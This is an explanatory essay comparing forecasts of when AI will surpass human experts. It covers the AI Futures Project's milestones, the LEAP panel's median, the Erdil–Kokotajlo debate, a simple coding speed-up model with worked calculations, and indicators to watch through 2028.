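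## Will AI pass humans at most tasks, and when?

Years ago, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg gave dates between 2028 and 2030, so we will learn in the next few years how accurate they were. Some forecasters now expect AI to outdo the best experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI by 2050.

### What people forecast now

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gives dates for several milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

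In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Three months later, their forecasts were much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive during 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

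In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil has also moved his forecast earlier. His median for full automation is now 2040, whereas in a 2025 interview with Patel he put AGI about three decades away.

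| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
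| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
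| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, but he now expects it within three (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

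As Lee points out, it is unclear how anyone will grade the State of AI Report's prediction in a year. Someone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI arrived in September could already count the prediction as correct. Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was almost as hard to check until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a precise definition. The essay then put the chance of Anthropic's expectation coming true at about 6%.

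### Do the dates differ because the definitions do?

Legg's forecasts for two definitions of AGI show how much the choice of definition can matter. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he at the time gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He now puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 somewhat higher.

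Metaculus also has an easier and a harder question about AGI. The easier one requires a system to pass four tests, none of them physical. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date for the harder question without affecting the date for the easier one.

Three to six years is much less than the gap between 2027 and 2050. Definitions can't easily explain the rest, because the AI Futures Project and LEAP are forecasting fairly similar things. LEAP's AGI has to beat top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, and the Forecasting Research Institute specified that it must do so in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI has to beat better people at more of their tasks. On the definitions alone, LEAP's AGI should come a little earlier, but the LEAP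 experts' median is more than twenty years later.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is further evidence that definitions explain only part of the gap. The researchers it surveyed put HLMI at 2047, three years before LEAP's date for AGI, even though HLMI is much harder to reach because it includes physical tasks. The choice of respondents evidently matters more than the exact question.

The clearest real disagreement is between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because both gave a probability for the same event by the same date. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree in their August forecasts for the automated coder. Their medians are only 26 months apart, but Kokotajlo is 90% sure there will be an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland is 90% sure only by October 2070. They work together and use the same definition and computer model, but differ mostly in how far they trust the model.

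LEAP's forecasts differ from the AI Futures Project's in three other ways. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. They were also predicting a vote of the panel, which could easily come a year or two after AGI. And the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by 2029 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance of the event by 2029 is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

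All this might account for several years of the gap. Most of the rest is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable. Every group it covers had moved its dates earlier in recent years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. So although they expect AGI around 2050, they see about a one-in-three chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be at least as large as agriculture's.

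The early forecasters predicted that AI would beat people at most intellectual tasks. That requires less than most of the events in the table, so someone who accepts LEAP's date of 2050 could still expect AI to beat the median professional at most desk tasks in the 2030s.

### Calculating a date from the speed-up of coding

The AI Futures Project's August forecast used a complex model, but Lifland and colleagues also give a simpler version with three inputs that anyone can check. The simpler version starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1. It assumes that this number doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level that corresponds to an automated coder.

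If S is today's speed-up, A is the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder, and D is the doubling time, then

months to go = D × log₂((A − 1) / (S − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is 2 today and 20 for the automated coder, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

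The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 12 months | 51 | November 2030 |
| Speed-up today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated coder at 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time, because it multiplies everything else. Being wrong about the automated coder's speed-up matters surprisingly little. Nobody has seen such a coder, but raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

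The evidence for the doubling time is poor. Anthropic's employees estimated in surveys that their coding speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos, the model employees were using in the later survey, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthens it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress had been slower. The doubling time would be distorted much less if employees overestimated the speed-up by the same proportion in every survey than if they had become more enthusiastic between surveys.

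The doubling time may also change. Lifland and colleagues expect it to shorten as AI takes over more of the work, but it could lengthen if the last few programming tasks are much harder to automate than the rest.

Lifland and colleagues checked the answer in two other ways, by extending the trends in METR's time horizons and in the leading company's revenue, and got similar dates. The agreement is weak evidence, although Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed "independently". He guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards confirming what it already believed. The revenue trend also can't last long. The group assumes revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in the autumn, and two years of sixfold growth would take that to $2.3 trillion, roughly three times the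 sales of Amazon or Walmart.

Lifland allows for mistakes in the model itself. An earlier version gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead similarly lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030, from 70% to 60%.

### What changed in November

The November update relies mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, and on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, or roughly 2^0.8. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

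They then made several new estimates of when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the employees' reported speed-up gives mid-2028. The earliest estimate, February 2027, comes from running the full model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 by November. Only a small minority of runs met that condition, and they had unusually fast settings. If METR's estimate is too high, this method keeps the wrong runs.

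Applying the same 80% to METR's speed-up range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end is no higher than the figure one version of the November estimate assumes for May, so if the low end is right, hardly anything had changed since the spring. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell which end is more likely.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. They want the industry to pause or slow down, which is a reason to check their assumptions more carefully, though it doesn't make their dates wrong.

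These forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027, a shift of two years in about eight months. The median is a useful summary of what Kokotajlo believes at the time, but it changes too much to support plans that depend on the exact month.

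### Reasons to expect more progress

The simplest reason is that the methods of the last few years are still working. In March 2025, Todd named four: training on more text and other data, reinforcement learning, letting models think longer before they answer, and writing software that lets them act as agents. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. If one stops working, the other three could still improve AI somewhat.

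Better algorithms also mean that progress wouldn't stop if companies ran out of money for chips. Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms account for 60% of normal progress. If that's right, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate while computing power stopped growing, an advance that would normally take two years would take a little over three. It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

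AI could speed up progress much more by doing AI research itself, and Erdil and Kokotajlo's main disagreement is about this. Researchers call the strongest version a software-only singularity, in which AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, which makes it better at finding further improvements.

Once AI does the research, whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months to double, and each doubling lets the AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. The times shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into four years. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost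 19, so progress slows.

Nobody has measured that ratio well enough to tell which case applies. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give a software-only singularity more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear fairly quickly. METR's report is evidence that AI has begun to speed up research, but that is compatible with both views.

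### Do all growth curves have to flatten?

Sceptics often point out that nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic spreads faster and faster until most people have caught the disease, then slows down. AI progress could follow the same S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and soon level off.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that growth will flatten but says this doesn't tell us when it will happen. Forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly expected trends to level off soon. Official forecasts kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it continued. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was well above their curve.

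For people who distrust all detailed models of AI, Alexander suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. After t years, the chance that it lasts at least another x years is then

t / (t + x).

If today's trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, though. The rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. By that count, the trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. Progress might then return to its slower 2019–2024 pace rather than stop, but the dates in the November update would still be much too early. Alexander is right that the burden of proof is on anyone who says progress will stop at a particular point, but his rule gives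 less support to forecasts that the recent pace will continue.

A curve can also flatten far above the human level. The speed record for aircraft levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, roughly nine times as fast as a diving falcon, because of what engines could do and what governments would pay for. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of Yudkowsky's institute, makes this argument about AI. According to the paper, once people automate a task that consists of computing, machines usually end up doing it far better than people. In Go, AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

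AI's success at Go shows that human ability isn't an upper limit. But Go is a poor guide to how fast AI will pass through the human range elsewhere, because a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from each game. AI has already spent much longer in the human range in office work than it did in Go. Language models also learn a great deal from text that people wrote, so it would be reasonable to expect slower progress once there is nobody better to copy. Reinforcement learning can take them further, but mainly where a computer can tell a good answer from a bad one.

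### Reasons AI might stall or stay partial

This dependence on clear feedback may be the best reason to expect partial success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a third to a half as long as on METR's.

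So AI can do checkable software tasks 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary ones it can do. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, ordinary software work would be only about 20 months behind. But both kinds of work are programming, and the lag could be far longer for work where nobody knows for years whether the result was good, such as choosing a company's strategy or bringing up a child.

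Money is a more predictable limit. Investment in AI infrastructure was on course for $650–700 billion in 2026. If it doubled every year, it would pass $5 trillion in 2029, around a twentieth of world output. Investors would need to see enormous profits long before then. Data centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. Leaving aside any help from AI, the AI Futures Project itself expects growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. When it put progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, it calculated that the steps from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the slower growth, they would take longer.

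Good training data could also run short. Lifland and colleagues assume in their model that data improve along with algorithms, and Lifland thinks modelling data properly would make the forecast dates a bit later. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to see how it could generate reliable new evidence about how patients respond to a drug.

Pinker made the same point about science in general, arguing that even a much faster thinker has to wait for experiments. AI couldn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, for example. Such waits would slow medical discoveries, but they wouldn't stop AI from being better than doctors at diagnosis, or better than researchers at designing trials. The need to wait for evidence is therefore a stronger argument against rapid changes in the world than against AI surpassing people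 at most intellectual tasks.

Physical work matters only under some definitions. Without capable robots, AI could reach LEAP's AGI and remain short of HLMI for decades.

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI down. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if everyone goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause before the superhuman researcher arrived would make its forecast impossible to score. LEAP's question has no such condition, so a long pause would make its experts' late date look better without showing that they had judged the technology correctly.

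### What to look for by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo gave a probability of "more than 50%" that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029. If we take that as 60%, it is about three times the probability Erdil gave, while Erdil gave twice Kokotajlo's probability that it wouldn't arrive by then. Neither result would prove who understood AI better, so it helps to watch some smaller developments as well.

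| What to measure | Favours fast progress | Favours slow or partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of coding, measured by experiment | 20 or more | Below about 6 |
| Remote Labor Index | Near 90% | Still below 50% |
| Pace of progress at other AI companies | Also doubles, with public evidence | Stays at the old rate |
| New office tasks that no one has used as a test before | AI meets the standard for an employee on most | AI still needs heavy correction |
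| Research judgement | AI picks projects better than senior researchers | AI is still little better than guessing |

The limits for coding come from the three-input model. With a doubling time of five months, the speed-up would pass 20-fold in May 2028, but with a doubling time of a year, it would be about 6-fold by the end of 2028. Employees' impressions are the weakest part of the forecast, so an experiment would be much better than another survey.

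On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance work, the best score rose from 2.5% in autumn 2025 to 15.8% in 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the odds of success. The same increase in the odds would take the score to 58%, and another would take it to 91%. If the best score is still below 50% at the end of 2028, more than two years after the 15.8% result, progress will have slowed sharply.

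Erdil gave Patel two predictions for 2027 that are unusually easy to check. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year. If AI can do both things Erdil predicts by the end of 2027, but companies still depend on human researchers, he will have been right that AI would get steadily better at new kinds of task without the runaway improvement that Kokotajlo expects.
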